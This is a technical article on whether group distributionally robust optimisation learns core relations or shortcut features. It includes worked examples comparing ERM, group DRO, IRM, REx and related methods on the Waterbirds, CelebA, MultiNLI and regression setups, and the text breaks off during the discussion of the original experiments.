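# Whether distributionally robust optimisation learns the underlying relation or shortcut features

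## Group DRO, shortcut features and what "the underlying relation" can mean

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a machine-learning model on examples that a developer has sorted into groups, concentrating on whichever group the model currently handles worst. Standard training instead lowers the average error over all examples. Researchers use group DRO mainly to counter shortcut features, which predict the label in the training data but not in every setting where people will use the model. Much of the literature calls them "spurious" features or correlations.

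The usual example is a classifier that sorts bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. In its training photographs, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against forest. After standard training, it may call a woodpecker a waterbird because there is a lake in the picture, or a gull a landbird because there are trees. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier of this kind in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. According to their slides on the work, its average error was 3%, but its error on waterbirds against land was 40%. Group DRO can close most of that gap.

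Researchers disagree about what the model has learned once the gap has closed. It may now recognise the bird itself, which is the core feature, the input feature whose relation to the label the task is about. Or it may only have stopped using the background, because the developer had singled it out, and still rely on some other regularity that nobody labelled. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes the goal as representations that capture "the fundamental relationship between inputs and output labels". The difference may never show on the kinds of photograph the model trained on, but it can show as soon as the photographs come from somewhere else.

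### From average loss to worst-group loss

Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It needs a loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$, a number that is large when a model with parameters $\theta$ does badly at predicting the label $y$ from the input $x$. ERM picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

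A rare group hardly affects this average. If one example in a hundred belongs to the group, the model can get the whole group wrong and lose only one percentage point of overall accuracy.

Distributionally robust optimisation changes what training minimises. The developer names an uncertainty set, a set of possible test distributions, and training lowers the expected loss under the worst of them. A great deal depends on how large the set is. One common choice takes in every distribution within some distance of the training data, but a generous distance lets in distributions that no one would ever meet, and the model then gives up accuracy to guard against them. Group DRO uses a narrower set. It treats the training data as a mixture of $m$ groups with distributions $P_1, \dots, P_m$, usually one for each combination of label and shortcut value, so that the bird photographs form four groups.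 The uncertainty set contains every mixture of those groups, in any proportions $q_1, \dots, q_m$ that add up to one. Writing $L_g(\theta)$ for the expected loss in group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal because the worst mixture is always a single group. The loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Putting all the weight on the worst group reaches that largest number. With two groups whose losses are 1.2 and 0.2, a mixture with a share $q$ of the worse group has a loss of $0.2 + q$, which peaks at $q = 1$. (In the vocabulary of linear programming, the optimum lies at a vertex.)

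Keeping the loss low on all four training groups therefore protects the bird classifier against any mixture of those groups, including one in which every waterbird stands in a forest. The protection covers only such mixtures, which change how often each group appears but not the photographs within each group. It doesn't extend to gulls on a city street or drawings of gulls.

The matching test measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Group DRO needs a group label on every training example, but at test time the model receives only the input.

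### The training algorithm

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) simplifies the method to a loop that computes the loss of every group, finds the worst group and trains on that group alone. An earlier algorithm did pick the worst group at each iteration, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own version keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and adjusts the weights gradually. In the restatement by *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022), all the weights start at $1/m$. One round of training on a small batch of examples runs as follows.

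1. Compute the average loss $\bar\ell_g$ of each group in the batch.
2. Multiply each weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q \bar\ell_g)$, where the step size $\eta_q$ sets how fast the weights react. Groups with a high loss gain most.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla \bar\ell_g$.

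The pseudocode in Sagawa and colleagues' original paper samples one random group and one example from it in each round, but they used batches in practice. *CTC-DRO* (2025), a paper on speech recognition across languages, describes the batch version.

To illustrate one round, suppose the model has one adjustable parameter, $\theta$, the weight it gives to water in the background as evidence for "waterbird". The two groups are waterbirds on water, with 95% of the examples and a loss of 0.2, and waterbirds on land, with 5% and a loss of 1.2. Relying more on the background would help on water and hurt on land, so let the gradients be −0.2 and +0.7. Both group weights start at 0.5, and we set $\eta_q$ to 1 to make the effect easy to see.

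The exponential update gives $0.5 \times e^{0.2} \approx 0.611$ for the birds on water and $0.5 \times e^{1.2} \approx 1.660$ for the birds on land. Dividing by their sum, 2.271, gives weights of 0.269 and 0.731. The weighted gradient is then $0.269 \times (-0.2) + 0.731 \times 0.7 \approx 0.458$. With a step size $\eta_\theta$ of 0.1, the parameter falls by 0.046, so the model relies a little less on the background. On the same data, ERM weights the groups by their frequency, and its gradient is $0.95 \times (-0.2) + 0.05 \times 0.7 = -0.155$. The parameter therefore rises by 0.016, which makes the model rely a little more on the background.

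If the losses stayed the same, a second round would raise the weight of the birds on land to 0.881. Over many rounds each weight grows in proportion to $\exp(\eta_q \times \text{the sum of the group's past losses})$, so a group on which the model does badly keeps gaining weight until the model improves on it. When the losses are equal, the weights stop changing. The procedure uses only the losses of groups that somebody has defined, with no reference to birds or backgrounds, and the parameter fell in the example because the groups differed in their background.

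Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, the expected gap between their algorithm's worst-group loss and the lowest achievable one shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the theorem does not apply to the models that people actually train this way. The extra computation took under 5% of running time in their experiments.

An overparameterised network is large enough to fit every training example, if need be by memorising it. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, and a model with zero loss everywhere is optimal for both ERM and group DRO. Taking the maximum over groups therefore has little effect on training at that point, even if the model still fails on rare groups at test time. Regularisation addresses this by stopping the model from fitting its training data perfectly. The two most important forms here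 are a strong penalty on large weights, which adds $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, and early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. The group DRO objective then affects which groups the model fits well, and Sagawa and colleagues got their large gains in worst-group accuracy under these conditions.

### Three standard datasets

Most of the evidence about group DRO comes from three datasets that Sagawa and colleagues divided into groups. In each, the smallest group contains about 1% of the training examples.

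| Dataset | Label | Shortcut feature | Origin of the shortcut | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | researchers pasted it in | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | already in the celebrity photographs | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) |
| MultiNLI | entailed, neutral or contradictory | negation word | writing habits of crowdworkers | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailed, with negation) |

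Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs in the CUB collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from a separate collection of scenes. Oceans and natural lakes served as water, and bamboo and broadleaf forests as land. Seabirds and waterfowl counted as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background and 5% have the other one. In the validation and test sets, each kind is split evenly between the two backgrounds, because otherwise the rare groups would be too small to measure. Ordinary projects lack such an even validation set, and Sagawa and colleagues point out that one as skewed as the training data would make it harder to tune a model for its worst group.

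The shortcuts in the other two datasets were already in the data. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, labelled with attributes such as hair colour and gender. Few of the men are blond, so a network can often predict "dark hair" correctly by recognising a man.

MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. The model judges whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers asked to write a contradiction often negated the premise, so words like *no* and *never* strongly predict the contradiction label. Sagawa and colleagues formed six groups from the three labels and the presence or absence of *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing* in the hypothesis. They also made their own split of the data, because the official test set is available only through online leaderboards, which do not report accuracy by group.

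All three benchmarks are constructed in one respect, even the two whose shortcut was already in the data, because researchers chose one shortcut, labelled it and defined success by it.

### Three meanings of "learning the underlying relation"

The vocabulary of this field is loose. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) complains that people often invoke spurious correlations without any formal definition, and Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, put numbers to the complaint. Of 287 papers they reviewed, 44% objected to a correlation because it fails to generalise and 36% because it is irrelevant to the task; some gave several reasons. Only 12 papers, or 4%, used a causal definition, although that is what "spurious" means in statistics. Claims that a model has learned the underlying relation are ambiguous in the same way. They can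 mean at least three things:

- **A.** The model is equally accurate in all the labelled groups.
- **B.** The model's prediction stays the same when only the shortcut feature changes.
- **C.** The model computes the causal mechanism behind the label.

Benchmarks measure A, or something close to it. The relevant score is worst-group accuracy, which is high only if the model does well in every group. Equal accuracy across groups is not enough, because a coin toss achieves that too. Computing worst-group accuracy requires only a test set with group labels. The dispute about group DRO concerns B and C.

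*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives B a precise form. Let $Z$ be the feature that ought not to matter, such as the background, and let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been with $Z$ set to $z$ and all else fixed. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if changing $Z$ alone never changes its output, so $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for any two values $z$ and $z'$. In Waterbirds, anyone with the cut-outs can make both versions of an input by pasting the same gull onto a lake and onto a forest. With most data nobody has the second version, and ordinary test data cannot show whether B holds.

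Such data can show a statistical trace of it. Where the label causes the input, as a bird's species determines how it looks, Veitch and colleagues proved that an invariant predictor must be independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label. Where the input causes the label, as the text of a product review leads readers to vote it helpful, the right condition can be different, and the two conditions generally conflict. With two labels, as in Waterbirds, equal accuracy in all groups guarantees independence within each label. A is therefore evidence for B, but only weak evidence, because the independence concerns whole groups of examples and B concerns every example. Fawkes (2023) showed in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that such independence does not limit how far a predictor can fall short of invariance.

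Meaning C comes from research on causal inference. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) considered data from several environments, such as different experimental settings, each with its own distribution. If a predictor uses all the direct causes of an outcome, its relation to the outcome stays the same in every environment, provided that nobody intervenes on the outcome itself. Other predictors may fail when conditions change. But if the environments hardly differ, many predictors look equally stable and the data cannot single out the causal one.

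A small example from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, makes the difference concrete. A variable $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ in turn causes $X_2$:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1$$

The causal rule predicts that $Y$ equals $X_1$, whatever the value of $\sigma^2$. The rule with the smallest squared error gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 in an environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and 0.95 in one with $\sigma^2 = 20$. This second rule predicts far better than the causal rule in both environments, but it fails completely once something other than $Y$ sets the value of $X_2$. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that training against the worse of the two environments does not help, because the second rule has the smaller error there too.

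Applying C to photographs takes some interpretation. As Arjovsky and colleagues concede, pixels are not variables in a tidy causal diagram. In the bird photographs, the species also causes the pixels, not the reverse. The nearest equivalent to C is a classifier that responds to the traits that distinguish a gull from a woodpecker. Such a classifier would ignore the background and so satisfy B. A classifier that ignored the background but relied on how large the bird appears in the frame could also satisfy B, but not C.

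On MultiNLI the two differ in the opposite direction. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", which contradicts a premise about a differential that compounds over time. Deleting "not" removes the contradiction. They describe a feature by two probabilities: that the label would change if the feature were different (necessity), and that adding the feature would produce the label (sufficiency). The name of a director in a film review scores low on both, while a negation word often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. A model that had learned the relation between two sentences would have to change its answer when a negation of this kind is deleted, and under B that change would count as a fault. For MultiNLI it is sensible to require that negation not decide the answer by itself.

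C may not always be worth having. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night sky. Both depend on the phase of the moon, so one reliably predicts the other even though neither causes the other. They also note that in Waterbirds, the background is irrelevant only by assumption. That assumption is reasonable for the benchmark's task, but a birdwatcher with a blurred photograph should use the lake as a clue to the species.

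Sagawa and colleagues claimed neither B nor C. In their closing discussion they wrote that "group DRO can prevent models from learning pre-specified spurious correlations". "Pre-specified" limits the claim to shortcuts that the developer has named and built into the groups, which for Waterbirds means the background. The claim does not cover what the network does with any other regularity in the photographs that correlates with the label.

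## Theory: what group DRO learns with unlimited data

If training data are unlimited and the optimiser always finds the best predictor, there is no sampling error, and what group DRO learns depends only on its objective and on how the developer defined the groups. Two examples are simple enough to solve exactly.

### A labelled shortcut and an unlabelled one

An example task has two equally common labels and two binary features. The core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The developer has annotated the shortcut and formed the usual four groups.

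When the features disagree, ERM minimises average error by following the shortcut, which is right more often. Its average error is 5%, but all the errors fall in the two groups where the shortcut predicts the wrong label, so its worst-group error is 100%. A predictor that follows the core feature has 10% error in every group.

No predictor can have a worst-group error below 10%. If the four groups have equal weight, each shortcut value occurs equally often with each label, so the shortcut gives no information about the label. The lowest possible average error on that balanced mixture is therefore 10%, and the worst group's error cannot be lower than the average. Group DRO follows the core feature, which lowers average accuracy by five percentage points.

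The result changes if we add a second shortcut that nobody has labelled. This shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time within every group, and its errors are independent of the other two features. It is the best single predictor on the balanced mixture, so group DRO relies on it instead of the core feature. Worst-group accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, which would count as an improvement on a benchmark.

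Suppose the unlabelled shortcut then stops predicting and becomes a coin toss, while everything else stays the same. The accuracies are as follows.

| Predictor | Average, training | Worst group, training | Average, after the change | Worst group, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (majority vote of all three features) | 98.8% | 85.5% | 92.5% | 45% |
| Group DRO (unlabelled shortcut) | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
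| Core feature alone | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

On average, ERM performs much better than group DRO after the change. ERM still uses the labelled shortcut, which together with the core feature can outweigh the unlabelled shortcut, which is now random. Group DRO no longer uses the labelled shortcut, so it depends entirely on the unlabelled one. If the developer also labels the second shortcut and forms eight groups, group DRO relies on the core feature again and returns to 10% error.

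### A regression example with two environments

The groups in the first example were well chosen, because some mixture of them made the labelled shortcut useless. Often a developer has only environments, such as two hospitals, in which the shortcut predicts well everywhere but to a different degree. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives a regression model of this kind:

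$$X_1 \sim N(0,1), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,1), \qquad X_2 = \beta Y + N(0,1)$$

As in the earlier example, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, but now the coefficient $\beta$, rather than the noise in $Y$, varies between environments. It is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, and at test time it could take any value, including a negative one.

A linear predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ has the error $(1 - b\beta)Y - aX_1 - b \cdot \text{noise}$. Substituting $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$ and squaring gives its expected loss, or risk:

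$$R_\beta(a,b) = (1 - b\beta - a)^2 + (1 - b\beta)^2 + b^2$$

The causal predictor has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and its risk is 1 for every $\beta$.

ERM minimises the average of $R_{10}$ and $R_{20}$. For a given $b$, the best $a$ is $1 - 15b$, which gives an average risk of $1 - 30b + 276b^2$. The minimum is at $b = 30/552 \approx 0.054$, with $a \approx 0.185$. The worse of the two environments is then $\beta = 10$, with a risk of 0.285.

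Group DRO lowers the risk at $\beta = 10$, while the risk at $\beta = 20$ rises, until the two are equal. The risks are equal when $b = 0$ or $a = 2 - 30b$. In the second case, both are $2 - 60b + 501b^2$, which is smallest at $b = 60/1002 \approx 0.060$. This gives $a \approx 0.204$ and a risk of 0.204 in both environments.

| Environment | ERM | Group DRO | Causal predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 10$ (training) | 0.285 | 0.204 | 1 |
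| $\beta = 20$ (training) | 0.084 | 0.204 | 1 |
| $\beta = 0$ | 1.67 | 1.64 | 1 |
| $\beta = -10$ | 4.23 | 4.51 | 1 |

Group DRO gives both $X_1$ and the shortcut $X_2$ about 10% more weight than ERM does, and the ratio of the two weights is exactly the same. Evening out the two training errors has not moved the predictor any closer to the causal one, and at $\beta = -10$ it does slightly worse than ERM. Near the training data, however, it beats the causal predictor for any $\beta$ between about 3.3 and 26.7, so it is the better choice for someone who expects $\beta$ to stay in that range.

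### Interpolation and extrapolation

A general result lies behind these numbers. Arjovsky and colleagues state it for the robust objective $\max_e (R_e - r_e)$, where $R_e$ is the risk in environment $e$ and $r_e$ is an optional baseline for how hard that environment is. With every baseline at zero, this is group DRO with environments as the groups. Under standard regularity conditions, weights $\lambda_e \ge 0$ exist such that the solution is a stationary point of the weighted sum

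$$\sum_e \lambda_e R_e,$$

that is, a point where the gradient of the sum is zero.

This follows from rewriting the problem as minimising a number $t$ subject to $R_e - r_e \le t$ for every environment, with a multiplier $\lambda_e \ge 0$ for each constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to $t$ to zero makes the multipliers add up to one, and doing the same for the model's parameters gives $\sum_e \lambda_e \nabla R_e = 0$. In the regression example, the multipliers are 0.67 for $\beta = 10$ and 0.33 for $\beta = 20$. ERM on a dataset mixed in those proportions would return exactly the group DRO predictor.

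No such weights lead to the causal predictor. At $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the derivative of $R_\beta$ with respect to $b$ is $-2\beta$. In a mixture of the two environments, it is $-2$ times a weighted average of 10 and 20. This is always negative, so giving $X_2$ a small positive weight lowers the risk on the mixture. The derivatives would cancel with weights of 2 and −1, but mixture weights cannot be negative.

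Arjovsky describes this as the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A robust method interpolates between its training environments, so a correlation that is strong in all of them stays in the predictor. To drop $X_2$, a method has to use the change in the relation between $X_2$ and $Y$ across training environments as evidence that the relation may also change in unseen ones. He concludes that "robustness at training time does not in general imply robustness at test time".

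### Methods that use differences between environments

Several methods try to use that warning. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input such that one and the same classifier $w$ on top of it is optimal in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e$$

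Solving this directly means solving one optimisation problem inside another. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes $w$ at the scalar 1 and adds a penalty on the squared gradient of each environment's risk with respect to $w$. The gradient is zero when rescaling the prediction would not reduce that environment's risk.

In the regression example, IRM requires that a regression of $Y$ on the prediction $aX_1 + bX_2$ have a slope of one in both environments. The causal predictor meets this requirement, but so does $-0.80X_1 + 0.060X_2$, which has no causal meaning. Both have an average risk of exactly 1, so IRM has no basis for selecting the causal predictor with only two environments. Adding an environment with a third value of $\beta$ rules out the non-causal predictor.

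That agrees with Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem for linear models, which requires at least $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently varied environments for $d$ inputs and a representation of rank $r$. With $r = 1$, this means three environments for two inputs and 199 for a hundred. Arjovsky and colleagues call the requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear models.

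*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath and colleagues, 2021) showed that on some simple problems the practical version of IRM fails to find the invariance and generalises worse than ERM, even when it has the full population distributions instead of samples. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) showed that IRM and similar objectives can work in linear models under strong conditions, but that these guarantees do not extend to more complex data.

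Risk extrapolation (REx) stays closer to group DRO. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) still minimise the worst case over weighted sums of the training risks, but they allow negative weights as long as the weights add up to one. The lower the weights may go, the more the objective penalises differences between the risks, and in the limit it forces the risks to be equal. A simpler variant, V-REx, adds a penalty on the variance of the risks. Either variant may raise the loss in the easier environments to match the others.

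In the regression example, equal risks across two environments are not enough to learn the underlying relation. The group DRO predictor already has a risk of 0.204 in both environments, $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 20$, so REx returns the same predictor. With a third environment that has a different $\beta$, equal risks require $b = 0$. This is because, for fixed $a$ and $b$, $R_\beta$ is a quadratic function of $\beta$, which can take the same value at three different points only if it is constant, and it is constant only if $b = 0$. The best choice of $a$ is then 1.

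The negative weights also have a concrete meaning here. With a third environment at $\beta = 30$, every linear predictor satisfies

$$R_{-10} = 6R_{10} - 8R_{20} + 3R_{30},$$

so keeping such combinations low protects the predictor in an environment that no mixture of the three could imitate. Krueger and colleagues' theorem for linear models uses the same quadratic argument. It requires three distinct interventions on every input variable, each of which sets the variable to a fixed value.

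REx has trouble when some environments are noisier than others. If the noise in $Y$ has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in another, the causal predictor has risks of 10 and 20, and a method that requires equal risks rejects it. Krueger and colleagues concede that IRM works better in such cases, since the best slope on the causal variable is the same in both environments.

Krueger and colleagues compared the methods on Coloured MNIST, handwritten digits that Arjovsky and colleagues coloured red or green. The label records whether the digit is below 5, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, so the shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. The colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% at test time. With unlimited data, group DRO would follow the colour, because it predicts the label better than the shape does even in the 80%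 environment, and test accuracy would be 10%. Krueger and colleagues measured 22.3% for group DRO, 17.1% for ERM and 68.7% for V-REx, though they mark some of their results as tuned on the test set. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0%.

The failure comes from the choice of groups. If the developer formed four groups from label and colour, the argument about the balanced mixture would apply again, and group DRO would learn to predict the label from shape, with 75% accuracy in every group.

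Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) report in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* that group DRO performs like V-REx on this task. This result is hard to reconcile with Krueger and colleagues' figures or with the calculation. Zhang and colleagues chose penalty weights and stopping times based on test accuracy, which may explain part of the difference.

Their main finding is that the penalties are hard to optimise. Nine methods of this type failed from a random start at all five penalty strengths they tried. In a second experiment, they started networks at the correct solution, which ignores colour, and continued training with the strongest penalty. With all six methods they report, the networks drifted back towards using colour. So even when an objective has the right optimum, training may not reach it or stay there.

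### Anchor regression and DRIG

Anchor regression and DRIG, two methods from statistics, have a more modest goal. They protect against shifts of limited size in the directions in which the training data already vary.

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler and colleagues, 2018) uses an "anchor", an outside variable such as the experimental batch or time period, that influences the data without being influenced by them. The method splits the prediction error into a part the anchor explains and a remainder, and multiplies the squared size of the first part by a number $\gamma$. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary least squares. For linear models, a larger $\gamma$ protects against proportionally larger shifts of the kind the anchor produces.

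When the anchor records the environment, the explained part is the average error in each environment. Every variable in the regression example has mean zero in both environments, so this part is zero for every predictor, and anchor regression returns the ERM solution for every $\gamma$. More generally, *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (November 2026) notes that using the environment as the anchor does not guarantee convergence to the causal coefficients, and gives a linear example where anchor regression does not recover them even as $\gamma$ goes to infinity.

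Distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG) can also use changes in variance. Shen and colleagues proposed it in *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023). It starts from a reference environment with risk $R_0$ and adds a multiple of the extra risk in the others:

$$R_0 + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e (R_e - R_0)$$

The weights $\omega_e$ sum to one. When $\gamma$ is large enough, the total weight on $R_0$ is negative, so DRIG extrapolates in the same sense as REx. If the noise variances differ between environments, DRIG protects against shifts in strictly more directions than anchor regression does.

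The theorem assumes a linear model in which only the noise changes between environments and the coefficients stay the same. It also assumes a reference environment with the least noise. The regression example breaks the first assumption, because $\beta$ is itself a coefficient. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (2025) extends this work beyond linear models. Even within linear models, the test data may shift in a direction in which the training environments never varied. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) shows that the training data then do not determine the worst-case risk. DRIG remains optimal only if the unseen part of the shift is vanishingly small. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, DRIG can recover the causal predictor, but Shen and colleagues need stricter assumptions for that than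 for robustness.

A hidden variable that affects both the inputs and the outcome is also a problem for IRM and REx. If its distribution differs between environments, so does the relation between the true causes and $Y$, and the causal predictor no longer has the property that these methods select for. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (Bellot and van der Schaar, 2022) illustrates this with a simulation whose true coefficients are 0 and 1. The reported estimates are 0.91 and −1.02 for ERM, 0.75 and −0.76 for IRM, and 0.14 and 0.62 for REx. The printed equations cannot have produced these figures, because at the stated setting they make $Y$ zero for every example, so the figures can't be used to support the argument.

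Bellot and van der Schaar propose equalising the gradients of the risks instead of the risks. Under their assumptions, this protects even against shifts in the hidden variable if the training environments already contain a shift of that type. They also argue that the causal predictor may be the wrong goal when hidden variables change, because a predictor that uses all the correlations can adjust better.

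### Is extrapolation really harder?

*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) examines the common assumption that ERM can interpolate but not extrapolate, and that extrapolation is much harder. It replaces the single test with a game of many rounds. In each round, a player picks a model, and an adversary then picks a weighted combination of a fixed set of environments on which to score it. The player's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, the player's average loss approaches that of the best single model.

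For interpolation, where the adversary may use only mixtures, they proved that no strategy can keep regret below the order of $\log T$. ERM on all the environments met so far achieves that rate. For extrapolation, they allowed negative weights down to some limit, as in REx. If the adversary can react to each move, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$. If the adversary has to fix its choices in advance, the best possible rate is of order $\sqrt{T}$, and a version of ERM with added noise reaches it, provided it can solve a hard optimisation problem in each round. Getting regret to grow more slowly than $T$ is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP.

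The common belief that extrapolation is harder than interpolation is correct for computation, but it exaggerates the difference in how many environments a learner needs to see. It also underrates ERM, which is optimal for interpolation and, with added noise, for extrapolation.

These results do not conflict with the regression example. The player can retrain after every round, whereas a model first tested on $\beta = -10$ after training cannot. Regret also compares the player with the best single predictor for the environments that came up. If those were only $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 20$, the best single predictor uses $X_2$, and a strategy with low regret will use it too. The theorems assume strongly convex losses, so they do not cover neural networks.

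### A causal predictor from a single distribution

All of the alternatives to group DRO above need several environments or an anchor. In October 2026, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, showed that under certain assumptions one distribution is enough. Their first assumption is that nature produces the outcome as

$$Y = g_0(X) + \varepsilon,$$

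where $g_0$ is the causal function and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $g_0(X)$. The inputs may include effects of $Y$, as long as $g_0$ does not use them.

Under this assumption, the error of the causal function is pure noise, with the same spread whether the prediction is high or low. A developer can check whether a candidate function has this property without new data, by comparing its mean squared error on examples with predictions below some threshold to its error on the whole dataset. For the causal function, the two errors are equal at every threshold. Each threshold creates a "synthetic environment" by reweighting the same data. Yang and colleagues combine the squared differences between the two errors over all thresholds into a penalty, multiply it by a number $\lambda$ and add it to the ordinary squared error.

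Other functions can also pass the check, so singling out $g_0$ requires a second assumption, that the predictions of every function that passes are uncorrelated with $\varepsilon$. Under this assumption, the minimiser approaches $g_0$ as $\lambda$ grows. With a finite sample, and under some further conditions, the squared estimation error is of the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$ if $\lambda$ grows like $\sqrt{n}$.

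The second assumption fails when inputs and outcome are jointly Gaussian, as in the regression example. At $\beta = 10$, the least-squares predictor is $(X_1 + 10X_2)/101$, and its risk is about 0.01, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. The least-squares predictor's error is independent of both inputs, so it passes the check at every threshold and the method returns it for every value of $\lambda$. Hidden variables can also violate the assumption. Yang and colleagues stress that the assumption cannot be tested with data from one distribution, so a function that passes the check need not be causal.

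When the method cannot identify $g_0$, it still offers some robustness for a fixed $\lambda$ to changes in how often high and low predictions occur, as long as the relation between $X$ and $Y$ stays fixed. This does not cover a change in $\beta$, which alters that relation. When several environments are available, the penalty can be combined with DRIG, which Yang and colleagues also tested on gene-perturbation data.

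### When group DRO recovers the core relation

Group DRO needs neither a penalty nor negative weights if the groups are right, and the condition on the groups can be stated exactly. Let $f^*$ be the predictor that makes the best use of the core feature alone. Group DRO selects $f^*$ if there are weights $\lambda_g \ge 0$, adding up to one, that satisfy two conditions:

1. On the mixture of groups with these weights, $f^*$ is the single best predictor.
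2. Every group with a positive weight is one on which the loss of $f^*$ is at its highest.

The proof takes one line. For any other predictor $f$,

$$\max_g L_g(f) \;\ge\; \sum_g \lambda_g L_g(f) \;>\; \sum_g \lambda_g L_g(f^*) \;=\; \max_g L_g(f^*)$$

Under the first condition, some mixture of the training groups must make everything except the core feature useless. The balanced mixture did this for the labelled shortcut. No mixture could do it for the unlabelled shortcut, which agreed with the label 95% of the time within every group. In the regression example, the weighted average of $\beta$ has to be zero. No weighting of environments with $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 20$ gives zero, but a weight of two thirds on $\beta = 10$ and one third on $\beta = -20$ does, and group DRO then returns the causal predictor exactly. The training data must therefore contain an environment in which the shortcut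 fails or reverses, because group DRO keeps using a shortcut that is only weaker in some environments than in others.

The second condition concerns how difficult each group is. Suppose birds are harder to recognise against the wrong background, so that the core feature is right 90% of the time when the background matches the label and 70% of the time when it doesn't. Following the core feature then gives a worst-group error of 30%. A predictor can lower this to 25% by following the core feature when it disagrees with the background and giving the opposite answer one time in six when the two agree. Group DRO ranks this rule above the core feature alone, even though the rule depends on the background. Subtracting baseline errors of 10% for the matching groups and 30% for the others in the robust objective would reverse that ranking, but the developer would have to know those numbers in advance.

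Both conditions hold if the core feature determines the label without error and the model can use it perfectly. The loss of $f^*$ is then zero in every group, however the groups are chosen. But ERM would also find $f^*$ if the training data included every combination of features. Arjovsky makes this point about photographs of cows, which usually stand on grass. The cow's shape, unlike the grass, predicts the label perfectly, so ERM would learn the shape given enough data from a single environment. Waterbirds resembles this case because the species determines the label. ERM's failures on waterbirds against land must therefore come largely from factors that the unlimited-data theory leaves out, such as the scarcity of those birds in the training set and the network's capacity to memorise them.

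## The original experiments and the role of regularisation

A large network can lower its training loss on a photograph just as well by memorising it as by recognising the bird. Group DRO alone therefore cannot stop the network from relying on the background and memorising the photographs where the background is misleading. In their original experiments, Sagawa and colleagues measured how much regularisation changes this.

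### Training until every example fits

The researchers fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard pretrained image classifier, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a pretrained language model, on MultiNLI. They used the same learning rate, tuned for ERM, for both ERM and group DRO. In the standard setting, they trained the image networks with the usual weak weight penalty, $\lambda = 0.0001$, for 300 passes (epochs) through Waterbirds or 50 through CelebA. By the end, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group.

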